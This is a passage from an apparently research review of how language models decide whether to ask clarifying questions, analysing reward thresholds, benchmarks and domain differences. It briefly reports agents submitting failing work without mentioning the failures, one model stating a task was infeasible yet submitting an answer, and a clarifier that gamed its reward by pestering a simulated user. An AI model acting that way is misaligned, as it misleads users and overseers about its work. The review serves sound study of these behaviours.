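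In the last column of the table, the models also received Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but they also made the models ask even less. Su and Cardie argue that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable, without checking whether it still has several readings. GPT-4o's judgements partly fit this explanation, because with passages it flagged only 62% of the ambiguous questions. However, it also flagged only 36% of the clear ones, down from 62%, so its selectivity gap grew from 18 points to 27. The gap grew for nine of the ten models, which means most became better at telling the two kinds of question apart and still asked less. This is stronger evidence than the headline comparison of a disconnect between recognising ambiguity and asking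 about it.

The two prompts may partly explain the results. One told the model to answer, while the other defined ambiguity and offered "ambiguous" as a possible verdict, so each encouraged the behaviour the researchers observed. Su and Cardie attribute the guessing to training that rewards answers that look helpful, but they did not compare models before and after such training. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

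Herlihy and colleagues found a similar disconnect in GPT-4 with prompts that did allow for asking. When a system message told it to consider whether it had enough information and respond accordingly, it behaved much as it did without the message. When the message told it to ask about important factors the user had left out, it asked far more, and often asked users who had said very little more than three questions at once. In *Grounding Gaps*, a prompt encouraging GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary raised the share of turns with clarifying questions from zero to about 1%, but the questions did not come where human supporters had asked theirs.

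In longer tasks, models more often fail to notice that information is missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave underspecified requests to deep research agents, which search many sources and write a report. Every agent most often proceeded without any sign that it had recognised a gap. When an agent did recognise one, it usually stated an assumption and carried on.

One reason may be that missing information is harder to notice than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the wording of an ambiguous request shows its competing readings, while nothing in the wording shows that a fact is missing. Someone asked "Who was the president?" can tell that they need to ask which country and when, but a patient's description of a headache may seem complete even though it omits the one symptom that would change the diagnosis.

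But the wording of a request can also hide what is missing. Pu and colleagues made agent tasks underspecified either by deleting a detail or by replacing it with a vague phrase such as "the file". Agents often made confident, wrong assumptions when they saw the vague phrase, but sometimes noticed that something was missing when the detail was deleted. "The file" seems to refer to something definite, so an agent that finds a plausible file has no obvious reason to stop and ask.

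### Confidence that stays high

An overconfident model guesses too often even if its rule for when to ask is sound. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) examined this with a simple game in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*. A person describes one of three grids of coloured squares, and the model picks the one it thinks was described. The grids may look quite different or nearly the same, so the researchers know which descriptions should be hard to match. Human players picked the right grid 92% of the time.

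Ali and colleagues first measured each model's confidence by having it choose a grid five times and calculating the share of choices that matched its most common one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read images, was right 53% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 77% of the time with 91% confidence, and GPT-5-mini was right 91% of the time with 99% confidence.

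The small Qwen model shows how much overconfidence can distort the decision to ask. If a right answer is worth 1 and asking would always lead to one, asking gains 0.47 on average, because the model's guesses are wrong 47% of the time. Calculated from the model's own confidence, the gain is only 0.12. With a penalty of 0.15 for asking, the model would therefore guess, even though the real gain is about three times the penalty.

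A second experiment prompted the models to ask a clarifying question when they were uncertain. GPT-5-mini asked on 13% of items and the large Qwen model on 24%. The small Qwen model, which had the most to gain from asking, never asked on the roughly 480 items that all three models played, and asked on about 0.2% of the full dataset.

GPT-5-mini was better at choosing when to ask than its measured confidence would suggest. It asked 6% of the time when the grids looked very different and 17% of the time when they looked alike. It had been right on only 71% of the items it asked about, but its measured confidence on those items was 96%. Repeated sampling evidently misses some of the difficulty that GPT-5-mini responds to, and a model that makes the same mistake five times gets a perfect confidence score. The large Qwen model asked in about a quarter of cases whether the grids were easy or hard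 to tell apart, so its habit seems to have little to do with uncertainty of any kind.

Many of its questions were also useless. One of the researchers read all 116 and judged 42% of them relevant to the task. In one case, the person had described the target as having a dark purple middle square, and the model asked which grid they meant, which only restated the task. The researcher answered the relevant questions and, for the others, gave a clearer description of the grid. After these replies, the model got 86 of the 116 items right, compared with 90 before, while its confidence rose from 87% to 90%. A difference of four items could be chance, but there is no sign that the replies helped.

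### A reply the model can't use

However unclear a request is, a model gains nothing by asking about it if the reply doesn't improve its answer. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, looked for this problem in conversations about company accounts. In one of them, the user asks for the percentage change in net sales "in that period", and the assistant should ask which product category they mean. After the user replies "Frozen Kefir", the assistant still has to work out from earlier turns that the period is 2018 to 2019, find the two sales figures in a table (1,434 and 1,617), and calculate an increase of 12.76%.

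Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, almost always answered ambiguous turns without asking for clarification. Fine-tuning on example conversations taught them to ask on about 70% of those turns, but when they asked, Llama's final answer was right only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%. Given written reasoning from GPT-4o at test time, a version of Llama trained on such reasoning asked on 96% of ambiguous turns, but only 13% of the answers that followed were right.

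Su and Healey conclude that interpreting the user's reply is the main bottleneck. Their measure can't quite establish this, because the simulated user responds "irrelevant" to any question that doesn't match the reference question. A wrong final answer may therefore mean that the model asked the wrong question and learned nothing. The models also answered only 38% (Llama) and 36% (Qwen) of the clear turns correctly after rightly deciding not to ask, so part of the low score comes from difficulty with tables and arithmetic.

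A model trained by reward would learn to guess under these conditions. Let *g* be the probability that its guess at the user's meaning is right, *k* the probability that it answers correctly when it has the right meaning from the start, *k′* the probability that it answers correctly after asking, and *c* the penalty for a question. Guessing is then worth *gk* and asking is worth *k′* − *c*, so asking pays only if

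$$k' - c > gk$$

In the first Harry Potter example, *g* was 0.7, *c* was 0.1, and the assistant always knew the dates, so *k* and *k′* were both 1. Asking was worth 0.9 and guessing 0.7. If the assistant gets the date right only 30% of the time even when it knows what the user means, asking is worth 0.20 and guessing 0.21, so guessing is slightly better even though the request is just as ambiguous.

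With Llama's figures from Su and Healey's test and the same *g* of 0.7, guessing is worth about 0.27 and asking about 0.28 before any penalty for asking. With Qwen's figures, guessing is worth 0.25 and asking 0.18, so guessing is better even with no penalty. These comparisons are rough because the ambiguous turns may be harder in other ways and nobody measured *g*.

If conversations with a question tend to score lower than those with a guess, reinforcement learning will make questions rarer. The model then trains on fewer replies and has less chance to learn how to use them, so the habit of guessing could become permanent. Su and Healey trained their models only by imitation, so this is a prediction, but double-turn labels also favor guessing, because a question that doesn't improve the answer at best ties with the guess, and ties go to the guess. Zhang and colleagues also used a separate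 model trained to answer after the user's reply. When they merged it with the model that asks, Llama 2's F1 score fell from 32.8 to 28.7.

A bonus for asking would be a poor fix for this kind of under-asking, because users would answer the model's extra questions and still get the wrong result. Training the model to answer better once it has the missing information would make asking more useful, and a reward based on the outcome could then favour questions without a bonus.

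### When guessing is right

Some apparent under-asking is not a mistake, because many unclear requests can be answered well without a question. Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 real requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. About 24% left out something critical. Another 58% left out only minor details and could still be answered well. An assistant that asked whenever anything was missing would question the user on about 82% of these requests, and in about seven out of ten of those cases it would be asking only about minor details.

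This is a good reason not to treat every unasked question as a failure, especially for trivia questions, where the user can often correct a wrong guess. But it doesn't justify almost never asking. If roughly a quarter of requests have a critical gap, a sound policy would be to ask about a fair number of them. GPT-4 asked and hedged somewhat more as requests became less complete, but even when something critical was missing, it usually answered directly.

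Guesses fail more often in long tasks that depend on exact details. Pu and colleagues removed details from 233 workplace tasks. Agents then always failed on 146, sometimes succeeded on 54, and reliably filled the gap on only 15. The other 18 had become different but valid tasks. The researchers chose details that looked important and hard to guess, so gaps in real requests are probably harmless more often.

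In another set of tasks, agents had to call software tools. Without being able to ask the user questions, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 61% of tasks with one missing detail and 39% of tasks with two. Letting it ask raised these figures by 13 and 42 points. A guess may be good enough when one detail is missing, but each additional missing detail is another chance to guess wrong.

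In three of the four conditions tested in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, deep research agents' reports lost more quality when the agent noticed a gap in the request and filled it with an assumption than when it showed no awareness of a gap. The paper's explanation is that the unnoticed gaps were often mild enough to fill with a plausible reading, while the noticed ones reflected real doubt about what the user wanted. If so, agents could avoid some of their worst guesses by asking about the gaps they already notice.

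## How does training to ask produce unnecessary questions?

The obvious cure for guessing is to reward a model for asking. But a model can rarely be certain that a request is ambiguous, so a reward for asking also determines how likely the ambiguity has to be before a question pays off. Let $L_n$ be the reward a model loses by asking a needless question and $L_m$ the reward it loses by guessing on an ambiguous request, each compared with making the right choice. A model that maximises its expected reward asks whenever the probability *p* that the request is ambiguous satisfies

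$$p > \frac{L_n}{L_n + L_m}$$

If wrongly skipping a question loses as much reward as asking a needless one, the threshold is 1/2. If it loses nine times as much, the threshold is 1/10, and the model should ask even when a request is 85% likely to be clear. That may suit an assistant that makes payments, but not one that answers trivia questions. Papers on clarification rarely state this threshold, so the ones below are derived from the rewards they publish.

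### The three rewards in CIGAsk

Li and colleagues tested their training method, CIGAsk, mainly on PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial tables described earlier. About 16% of those questions are ambiguous. In one example, the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can reason privately and ask up to three questions before answering. GPT-4o plays the user. It has access to the intended year, but under its prompt it must not give any figures and must push back when a question is vague.

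For each request, training scores five of the model's conversations. Part of each score is an answer reward between 0 and 1 that measures how many words the final answer shares with the correct one.

Each question also earns an information-gain reward. A frozen reference model, which training never updates, estimates how probable the correct answer is given the conversation so far, once with the user's reply included and once with it deleted:

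$$\text{IG} = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{without reply})$$

Suppose a clarifying question gets the reply "as of December 31, 2019", which raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.6. The gain is log 2, or about 0.69. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the question receives a reward of about 0.21. A question such as "Could you provide more context?" receives almost no reward because it only gets the user to repeat the request.

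Finally, a bonus depends on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous and whether the model asked anything at all:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | −0.30 | 0 |

If a request has probability *p* of being ambiguous, the expected bonus is 0.3*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.6*p* − 0.3, for asking and −0.3*p* for not asking. Based on the bonus alone, asking is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/3. Li and colleagues gave no bonus for not asking about a clear request, because they reserved the positive bonus for conversations that clarify an ambiguous one. As a result, a model that estimates a request is 60% likely to be clear still does better by asking. If not asking about a clear request also received a bonus of 0.30, the threshold would be 1/2.

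The answer reward lowers the threshold for asking further. If asking improves the answer to an ambiguous request by 0.3 and makes no difference to a clear one, failing to ask about an ambiguous request loses 0.9 instead of 0.6, and the threshold falls to 1/4. A penalty for taking up the user's time would raise the threshold, but the reward on PACIFIC doesn't include one.

Another feature of the training does raise the threshold. The algorithm compares the five conversations about each request and divides the differences in score by their spread. The bonus makes the score gap between asking and not asking 0.6 on an ambiguous request and 0.3 on a clear one. But if nothing else varies, the spread is also twice as large on the ambiguous request, so dividing by it makes the two gaps equal. Asking about a clear request then counts as much as failing to ask about an ambiguous one, which gives a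 threshold of 1/2. Answer scores vary too, so the bonus's effective threshold should lie between 1/3 and 1/2.

### What the model learned on PACIFIC

All of the results below are for the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B. Answer F1 is the answer reward averaged over the test set.

| Version | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Selectivity gap | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer at once | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.312 |
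| Prompted to ask every time | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.177 |
| Prompted to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | −8.1 | 0.481 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.581 |
| Full CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61.3 | 0.795 |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 13.5 | 0.736 |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 59.6 | 0.744 |
| CIGAsk without either | 8.7% | 3.5% | 5.2 | 0.683 |

Needless questions can waste time and make answers worse. Asking every time lowered F1 from 0.312 to 0.177, and since only 16% of the requests are ambiguous, most of the drop almost certainly came from clear ones. Vague questions contribute to this. In the carryforward example, a prompted model asked for more context, got no useful information, and gave a wrong total of 131,028. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure for 2019, 73,260.

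Reinforcement learning started from a fine-tuned model that asked no clarifying questions in the test, even though it had trained on about 1,300 conversations that included them. The full version's false alarms therefore appeared during reinforcement learning, and the bonus accounts for many of them. Adding the bonus to a reward for answers alone raised the hit rate from 8.7% to 76.3% and the false-alarm rate from 3.5% to 16.7%. Because clear requests are much more common than unclear ones, the model asked about 11 more needed questions and 11 more unnecessary ones for every 100 requests.

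Without the bonus, the share of failed questions also roughly doubled. The model often wrote a question and then supplied a plausible answer itself, or restated the request as a statement, so the simulated user had nothing to respond to.

Adding the information-gain reward on top of the bonus produced about 2 more needed questions per 100 requests and 8 more needless ones. This is surprising because the reward is supposed to teach the model what to ask. Training also scores each question's information gain relative to the other questions about the same request, so an average question gains nothing from it. The reward probably encourages asking indirectly, because better questions lead to better answers and the answer reward then favours asking. In signal-detection terms, the model became much more likely to ask (its bias against asking went from 0.13 to −0.25) but hardly better at telling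 ambiguous requests from clear ones (its sensitivity rose only from 1.68 to 1.78). F1 did rise from 0.744 to 0.795, which some users would consider worth the extra questions.

In the test data, 16% of requests are ambiguous, and the trained model has a hit rate of 87.3% and a false-alarm rate of 26.0%. Under the same bell-curve assumption, these figures imply that the model asks once the probability of ambiguity exceeds roughly 11%, far below the 1/3 threshold implied by the bonus.

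But the reward doesn't fully explain the needless questions, because other models trained with it asked far fewer of them. Li and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B, which reached a hit rate of 81.3% with only 3.1% false alarms, and to Zephyr-7B, which reached 71.2% with 4.4%. These two models' implied thresholds are 42% and 41%, inside the expected range of 1/3 to 1/2. A smaller Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, had 53.9% hits and 17.9% false alarms. Qwen models may be more inclined to over-ask under this reward.

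Chance is another possible explanation, because each result comes from a single training run. The test set has about 310 ambiguous requests and 1,640 clear ones, enough to measure either rate to within a few percentage points, but nobody knows how much the rates would change if the training were repeated. All the models are also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

The hit rate and false-alarm rate both rose when the bonus increased from 0.1 to 0.3, then fell at 0.5. They were 68.1% and 17.5% at 0.1, and 78.9% and 18.8% at 0.5. According to the formula, a larger bonus should make the model slightly more reluctant to ask, because it outweighs the answer reward and pulls the threshold back up towards 1/3. That fits the fall but not the rise.

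The version without the bonus matches the formula even less well. It has no penalty for asking about a clear request and still rewards informative questions, so the model should ask even when a question has only a modest chance of improving the answer. Yet it asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous requests. A threshold describes the behaviour that would earn the most reward, but a model that starts out never asking may not learn that behaviour in 300 training steps. If none of its five conversations about a request contains a question, training can't reinforce asking.

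### Rewards that make almost any question worth trying

CIGAsk at least penalises questions about clear requests. Other methods start from tasks where something is always missing and reward the search for it.

Trinh and colleagues trained an agent on tasks like those in their benchmark, each with several deliberate gaps. A question earns 0.3 if it targets a gap and loses 0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats an earlier one. If a question has probability *p* of earning the 0.3, its expected reward is 0.3*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/4.

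At the end of the task, the agent also receives a reward equal to the share of the gaps it found. Tasks in the benchmark average 3.8 gaps, so finding one adds about 0.25. A question that finds a gap is then worth about 0.55, and asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a gap is above about 0.15. If each question has a one in five chance, five questions will find one gap on average. The agent gains 0.55 for that question and loses 0.4 for the other four, so its total reward rises even though four of its five questions were useless. The agent gets no reward for completing the task, so it can only earn reward by asking questions.

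Trinh and colleagues designed this reward to stand in for Ask-F1, their combined score for precision and recall, because Ask-F1 gives too little feedback during training. But the reward can encourage questions that lower Ask-F1. If every question on target finds a new gap, Ask-F1 is twice the number of gaps found, divided by the number of gaps plus the number of questions. Another question then raises the score only if its chance of success is more than half the current score. An agent with an Ask-F1 of 50% should ask only questions with at least a 25% chance of success, but the training reward still favors asking at 16%. The two thresholds match when Ask-F1 is about 31%, and the reward encourages too many questions when Ask-F1 is higher than that.

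*When and What to Ask* describes an even more lopsided reward. During the part of the conversation meant for gathering information, the model loses 2.0 if it answers and 0.8 if it asks a question that targets no missing information. It gains 0.8 for a question that targets some of the missing items and 1.0 for one that covers them all. On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1.0, a wrong one loses 1.0, and another question loses 2.0. As written, a useless question followed by a wrong answer totals −1.8, which is still better than the −2.0 for answering at once. The threshold is effectively zero, since even a model certain that nothing was missing would do better to ask first.

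This habit does little harm in training, because each request either lacks something or contains a false claim that the model should correct. Answering the incomplete requests immediately would be premature, and the paper reports gains in accuracy and conversational efficiency. But when a request is complete, the same habit would make the user spend a turn answering an unnecessary question.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards questions without penalising needless ones. It trains a model to handle bookings and similar tasks, and instructs it to decide whether a clarifying question is necessary. But the model gets the full reward for correct formatting only if its output contains both private reasoning and a clarifying question. A language model then adds a score for the quality of the question. A reply that only carries out the request can earn at most part of the formatting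 reward, so asking earns more whatever the request says.

Early in this training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the conversation contained everything it needed, even when information was missing. Later it wrote that it should confirm the user's travel plans "to avoid any mix-ups". Acikgoz and colleagues interpret this change as more careful thinking. The same change would be expected if the model had learned to justify a question every time, and examples from requests that need a question can't show which explanation is right.

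When Acikgoz and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, its share of completed tasks rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1%. The average conversation also shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, but a lower average doesn't rule out needless questions. A failed conversation can last up to 20 turns, so a model that prevents failures can add a pointless question to every successful booking and still lower the average. The researchers don't report a false-alarm rate, but they acknowledge that without a penalty, the reward could lead to long or repetitive questions in other settings.

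### Too few clear requests in training

Even a balanced reward can teach a model to ask about everything if most of its training requests are ambiguous. A model that can't tell ambiguous requests from clear ones, trained only on CIGAsk's bonus, should learn either always to ask or never to ask, depending on which earns more on average. On PACIFIC, where 16% of requests are ambiguous, never asking earns −0.05 and always asking earns −0.20, so the model should learn never to ask. On the trivia set that Li and colleagues also used, where 79% are ambiguous, never asking earns −0.24 and always asking earns 0.17, so it should learn to ask every time.

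The mix of requests also affects how much a model gains by learning to tell clear requests from unclear ones. On PACIFIC, a perfect model would score about 0.10 more per request than one that never asks. On the trivia set, it would score only 0.06 more than one that always asks, and on a set with no clear requests it would score no higher. Training on such a set can still teach a model what to ask about, but it doesn't reward the model for recognizing when a question is unnecessary.

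Several training sets contain only incomplete requests. Every task that Trinh and colleagues built has gaps. Acikgoz and colleagues generated about 25,000 conversations and kept only those in which the assistant completed the task by clarifying something. For preference training, they also paired successful conversations that include clarifying questions with failed ones that leave them out. A model could pick the better conversation in every pair just by preferring the one with questions. Models trained on these pairs completed 45.7% of the tasks in their test, nearly as many as with reinforcement learning, but the test can't show how a model that learned this rule would handle a simple, complete request.

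Adding examples of difficult cases can also skew the training data toward asking. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) built a game from shopping dialogues in which the user mentions an item such as "that jacket" and the assistant has to work out which one. Of the 11,082 real training episodes, 67% need no question and only 162 need three. To give the model more practice with longer exchanges, they added 18,600 synthetic episodes so that equal numbers needed zero, one, two and three questions. This reduced the share that need no question to 25%.

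The shift is similar for individual decisions, because an episode that needs three questions supplies three examples of asking and only one of answering. Asking was the right move in about 30% of the examples from the real episodes, but in about 60% after the synthetic episodes were added. This need not cause over-asking in the game, because the model sees a list of candidate items, and an unambiguous episode has only one. Ordinary conversation has no equally visible sign of whether a request is ambiguous, so a model is more likely to rely on how common questions were in its training.

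Khebour and Krishnaswamy use the synthetic episodes only for imitation. They point out that imitation also can't teach the model whether a needless question is worse than a wrong answer, because it treats both simply as departures from the example. Their game scores the two differently. A correct answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. If one question would reveal the correct answer, asking yields 0.9 points and guessing with confidence *g* yields 2*g* − 1 on average, so the model should ask whenever its confidence is below 95%.

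Khebour and Krishnaswamy's method, BACE, separates the decision to ask from the wording of the question. A frozen model writes one candidate question and one candidate answer, and a small trained component estimates the value of each and picks the better one. The reinforcement learning uses only real episodes, most of which need no question. They report that BACE chooses the right number of questions more consistently than two standard reinforcement-learning methods. Because the model that writes the questions is frozen, a developer can make BACE ask fewer questions without risking their quality.

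### Questions that sound good and questions that inform

A reward that scores questions on how they read can also encourage needless ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares such a reward with one based on information gain. In its test, an agent handles simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, using software tools to look up and change orders or bookings. After each tool call, a separate small model, the clarifier, decides whether to ask the customer a question.

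Their information-gain reward resembles CIGAsk's, but it measures how much a question and its reply raise the probability of the customer's full goal rather than the correct answer. In one case, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers. Asking how they want to pay brings out a gift card number and earns 0.65. Asking them to confirm the exchange they have already requested earns −0.05, because the reply adds text but no information. Staying silent earns exactly 0.

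Training therefore compares silence with each possible question, and the reward can teach the clarifier when to ask without any labels for ambiguity. CIGAsk uses information gain only to rank questions against each other, so it also needs a labelled bonus. But the clarifier's penalty for a useless question is so small that, with the two values from the sneaker example, asking has a higher expected reward than silence once the chance of a useful reply exceeds about 8%. The penalty also doesn't account for the customer's patience, so a tedious question that yields a little information still gets a positive reward.

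The table shows results for an agent based on Qwen3-8B and different versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier. The clarifiers were trained only on shop tasks.

| Clarifier | Clarifications per task | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 14.3% |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| Trained on judged question quality | 2.9 | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the reply | 2.4 | 15.6% | 10.0% |
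| Trained on information gain | 1.3 | 18.3% | 17.3% |

The clarifier in the third row was trained on a language model's rankings of candidate questions by quality and relevance. A well-phrased question can rank highly even if the customer's reply will change nothing. This clarifier asked more than twice as often as the one trained on information gain, but did no better on shop tasks and worse on airline tasks. It still asked less than the untrained clarifier, so the training left some existing over-asking in place rather than creating it.

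These differences are uncertain. The airline test has only 50 tasks, so the gain from 14.3% to 17.3% is one or two tasks, although Deng and colleagues averaged three runs. The fourth row is another reason for caution, because that version did worse after a change that shouldn't affect which questions the training favours. It doesn't subtract the probability the goal had before the question, but that amount is the same for every candidate question in a given situation, and the training algorithm uses only the differences between candidates. The weaker results may come from how the training scored silence, or from chance.

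Deng and colleagues also found that an overly helpful simulated user can teach a model to pester people. In early experiments, the simulated customer treated a vague question as a cue to reveal the next part of its goal. The model soon learned to keep asking whether the customer had anything else to add. These questions earned high rewards because each reply contained new information, but real customers with nothing to add would have found them maddening. The researchers fixed this by having the simulated customer answer "No, that's all", so that only specific questions were worth asking. CIGAsk's simulated user pushes back against vague questions in a similar way.

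### How often training leads to over-asking

Direct evidence of over-asking after training is scarcer than these rewards would suggest, partly because few papers report a false-alarm rate. CIGAsk's 26% rate on Qwen2.5-7B is one of the clearest cases. Another is the Llama 2 model trained with double-turn labels, which asked about more than half of all requests and chose which ones barely better than chance. A third is the household-planning model fine-tuned to ask, many of whose questions seemed of little use.

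Other trained models ask too little. M R and colleagues' models stopped asking too early, even when they could ask up to twice as many questions as there were missing details. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, found that an assistant trained by reinforcement learning was accurate while asking less often than one given only a few examples in its prompt.

Whether training seems to cause unnecessary questions depends on the model used for comparison. The fine-tuned Qwen model never asked anything, so compared with it, CIGAsk's 26% false-alarm rate looks like a harm caused by training. The same model, without fine-tuning and prompted to decide for itself whether to ask, asked about clear requests more often than ambiguous ones. Compared with that version, CIGAsk asked over a third fewer needless questions and far more of the needed ones. Training may therefore reduce needless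 questions in a product that already asks because of its prompt, but it will add them to one that has never asked.

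## How does the asking rate change from one domain to another?

Without further training, the same model can ask often in one kind of task and rarely in another. In Pu and colleagues' tests on incomplete tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the user a question in 73% of runs on tool-use tasks and 11% of runs on software tasks. The lower rate could be sensible if fewer of the software tasks needed a question. Judging that requires knowing what the model learned by asking and what happened when it didn't ask.

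### Database queries and software engineering

The most detailed comparison comes from HiL-Bench, the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues. Half of its 300 tasks require a database query and half require a change to a large existing codebase. Domain experts took complete tasks from two older benchmarks, BIRD for databases and SWE-Bench Pro for software, and introduced three to five gaps in each task. Some gaps are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that gives no time limit. Others are vague phrases, such as "countries in the Middle East", or contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

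The agent can explore the database or the code, and it can use a tool to question a simulated human. The researchers kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without that tool and at least one model passed close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information. So an agent that fails with the tool most likely didn't ask the right questions.

The table shows three of the models. A pass means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

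| Model and domain | Questions per task | Gaps resolved | Question precision | Passes, full information | Passes, has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 4.5 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 4.7 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 6.6 | 59.2% | 35.6% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 2.7 | 36.2% | 47.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
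| GPT-5.4, databases | 1.7 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 1.8 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |

Claude asked almost the same number of questions per task in both domains, but fewer of them were useful in software. About 2.4 of its questions per database task were on target, compared with 1.2 per software task, and the number of useless ones rose from about 2.1 to 3.5. It also missed more of the information it needed in the software tasks.

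Gemini instead asked fewer than half as many questions in software. A larger share of them were on target, but it resolved far fewer gaps. GPT-5.4 asked few questions in either domain, and about the same share were on target in each.

These shifts are large enough to change the ranking of the models. Of the four models in the main evaluation, Claude had the highest Ask-F1 on databases (57.5%) and the lowest on software (29.9%). Ask-F1 combines precision with the share of gaps resolved. A developer who chose an agent because it asked good questions about databases could easily pick the wrong one for code.

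Pass rates fell more sharply than the share of gaps resolved, because an agent generally has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps finds all four about 14% of the time. With a 35% chance, it finds all four 1.5% of the time. Claude also has a lower pass rate on the software tasks when given full information, so some of its drop comes from those tasks being harder for it.

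GPT-5.4's results don't fit this calculation. With a 23% chance of finding each gap, it would find all four in fewer than 1 in 300 attempts, yet it passed 17.3% of the database tasks. Lucky guesses could account for a few of these passes. The rest suggest that it asked thoroughly on some tasks and hardly at all on others, averaging 1.7 questions per task. In software it resolved slightly more gaps on average but passed almost nothing, probably because its questions were spread more evenly across tasks.

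### Why the two domains differ

Trinh and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a model can fill in from general knowledge. Software tasks draw on common engineering practice, which models have learned well, so an agent fills a gap with a plausible default. Database tasks depend more on an organisation's own definitions. No general convention determines which of seven similar rating columns holds the "overall" rating, so the agent is more likely to detect that information is missing.

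The researchers' reading of failed runs offers some support. On database tasks, Claude wrote in its reasoning that a task was infeasible and then submitted an answer anyway, but only in a handful of runs. The researchers found no such statements in the software runs they inspected, where agents submitted work that failed tests without mentioning the failures.

The explanation fits some models much better than others. Of the ten models on the paper's full leaderboard for the benchmark, six resolved a larger share of the gaps in databases, and four (the three GPT models and Grok-4.20) resolved a larger share in software. If database gaps were simply easier to recognise, they should have been easier for these four models too. How a model handles a gap when it has a plausible default seems to depend on the model as well as the domain.

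The mix of gaps also differs between domains. Contradictions make up 31% of the gaps in software and 13% in databases. This could explain some of the difference, but Trinh and colleagues don't report how often each model resolved each type of gap in each domain.

Another of their experiments shows how much a model's questions depend on what it can look at. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the tool for asking questions, but no access to the database, its documentation or the business rules. The share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The loss was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself, and greatest for missing facts and vague phrases. A request to count "overcrowded" schools, for example, seems clear until the agent looks for a column that records overcrowding and finds none.

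So most of these gaps don't show in the wording of the request, and a model that decides whether to ask by reading only the request would miss nearly all of them. But the experiment tested one model on only the database half of the benchmark, so it can't show whether agents resolve fewer gaps in software because the relevant facts are harder to find in a large codebase.

At least one newer model has narrowed the difference between the domains. GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the gaps in software and 52% in databases, and it passed 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the database tasks. Its questions were still less precise in software (43%) than in databases (69%). Claude Opus 4.7 kept almost the same split as its predecessor, resolving 35% of the gaps in software and 63% in databases. Kimi K2.6 passed none of the software tasks and 29% of the database tasks.

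Scale Labs, the benchmark company's rankings site, lists much higher scores for later models: 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.9 for MuseSpark 1.3 and 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models in the paper, had a combined pass rate of 29% and an Ask-F1 of 53%, so agents have probably become much better at asking on this benchmark. But the summary ranking gives only one score per model, which could hide a gap between domains as large as Claude's.

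### Agents that stop asking

HiL-Bench measures how well agents ask when every task needs several questions. Pu and colleagues make a simpler comparison, using the share of runs in which an agent asks at least one question. Their 285 incomplete tasks come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, in which agents use tools connected to outside services; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of code repairs.

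| Model | Tool use | Office work | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

All four models that attempted the software tasks asked least often on them, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-5.2's asking rate was 16 points lower on software than on tool use, and Sonnet's was 62 points lower.

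The software tasks did need fewer questions. Only 31% of them were outcome-critical (agents always failed without the missing information), compared with 50% of the tool-use tasks. Another 35% were benign (agents reliably filled the gap themselves), compared with 20%. But this difference can't explain Sonnet's drop. If Sonnet had kept the same asking rate for each type of task, it would still have asked in at least 57% of the software runs, even if it had concentrated its tool-use questions on the most critical tasks as much as its 73% asking rate there allows.

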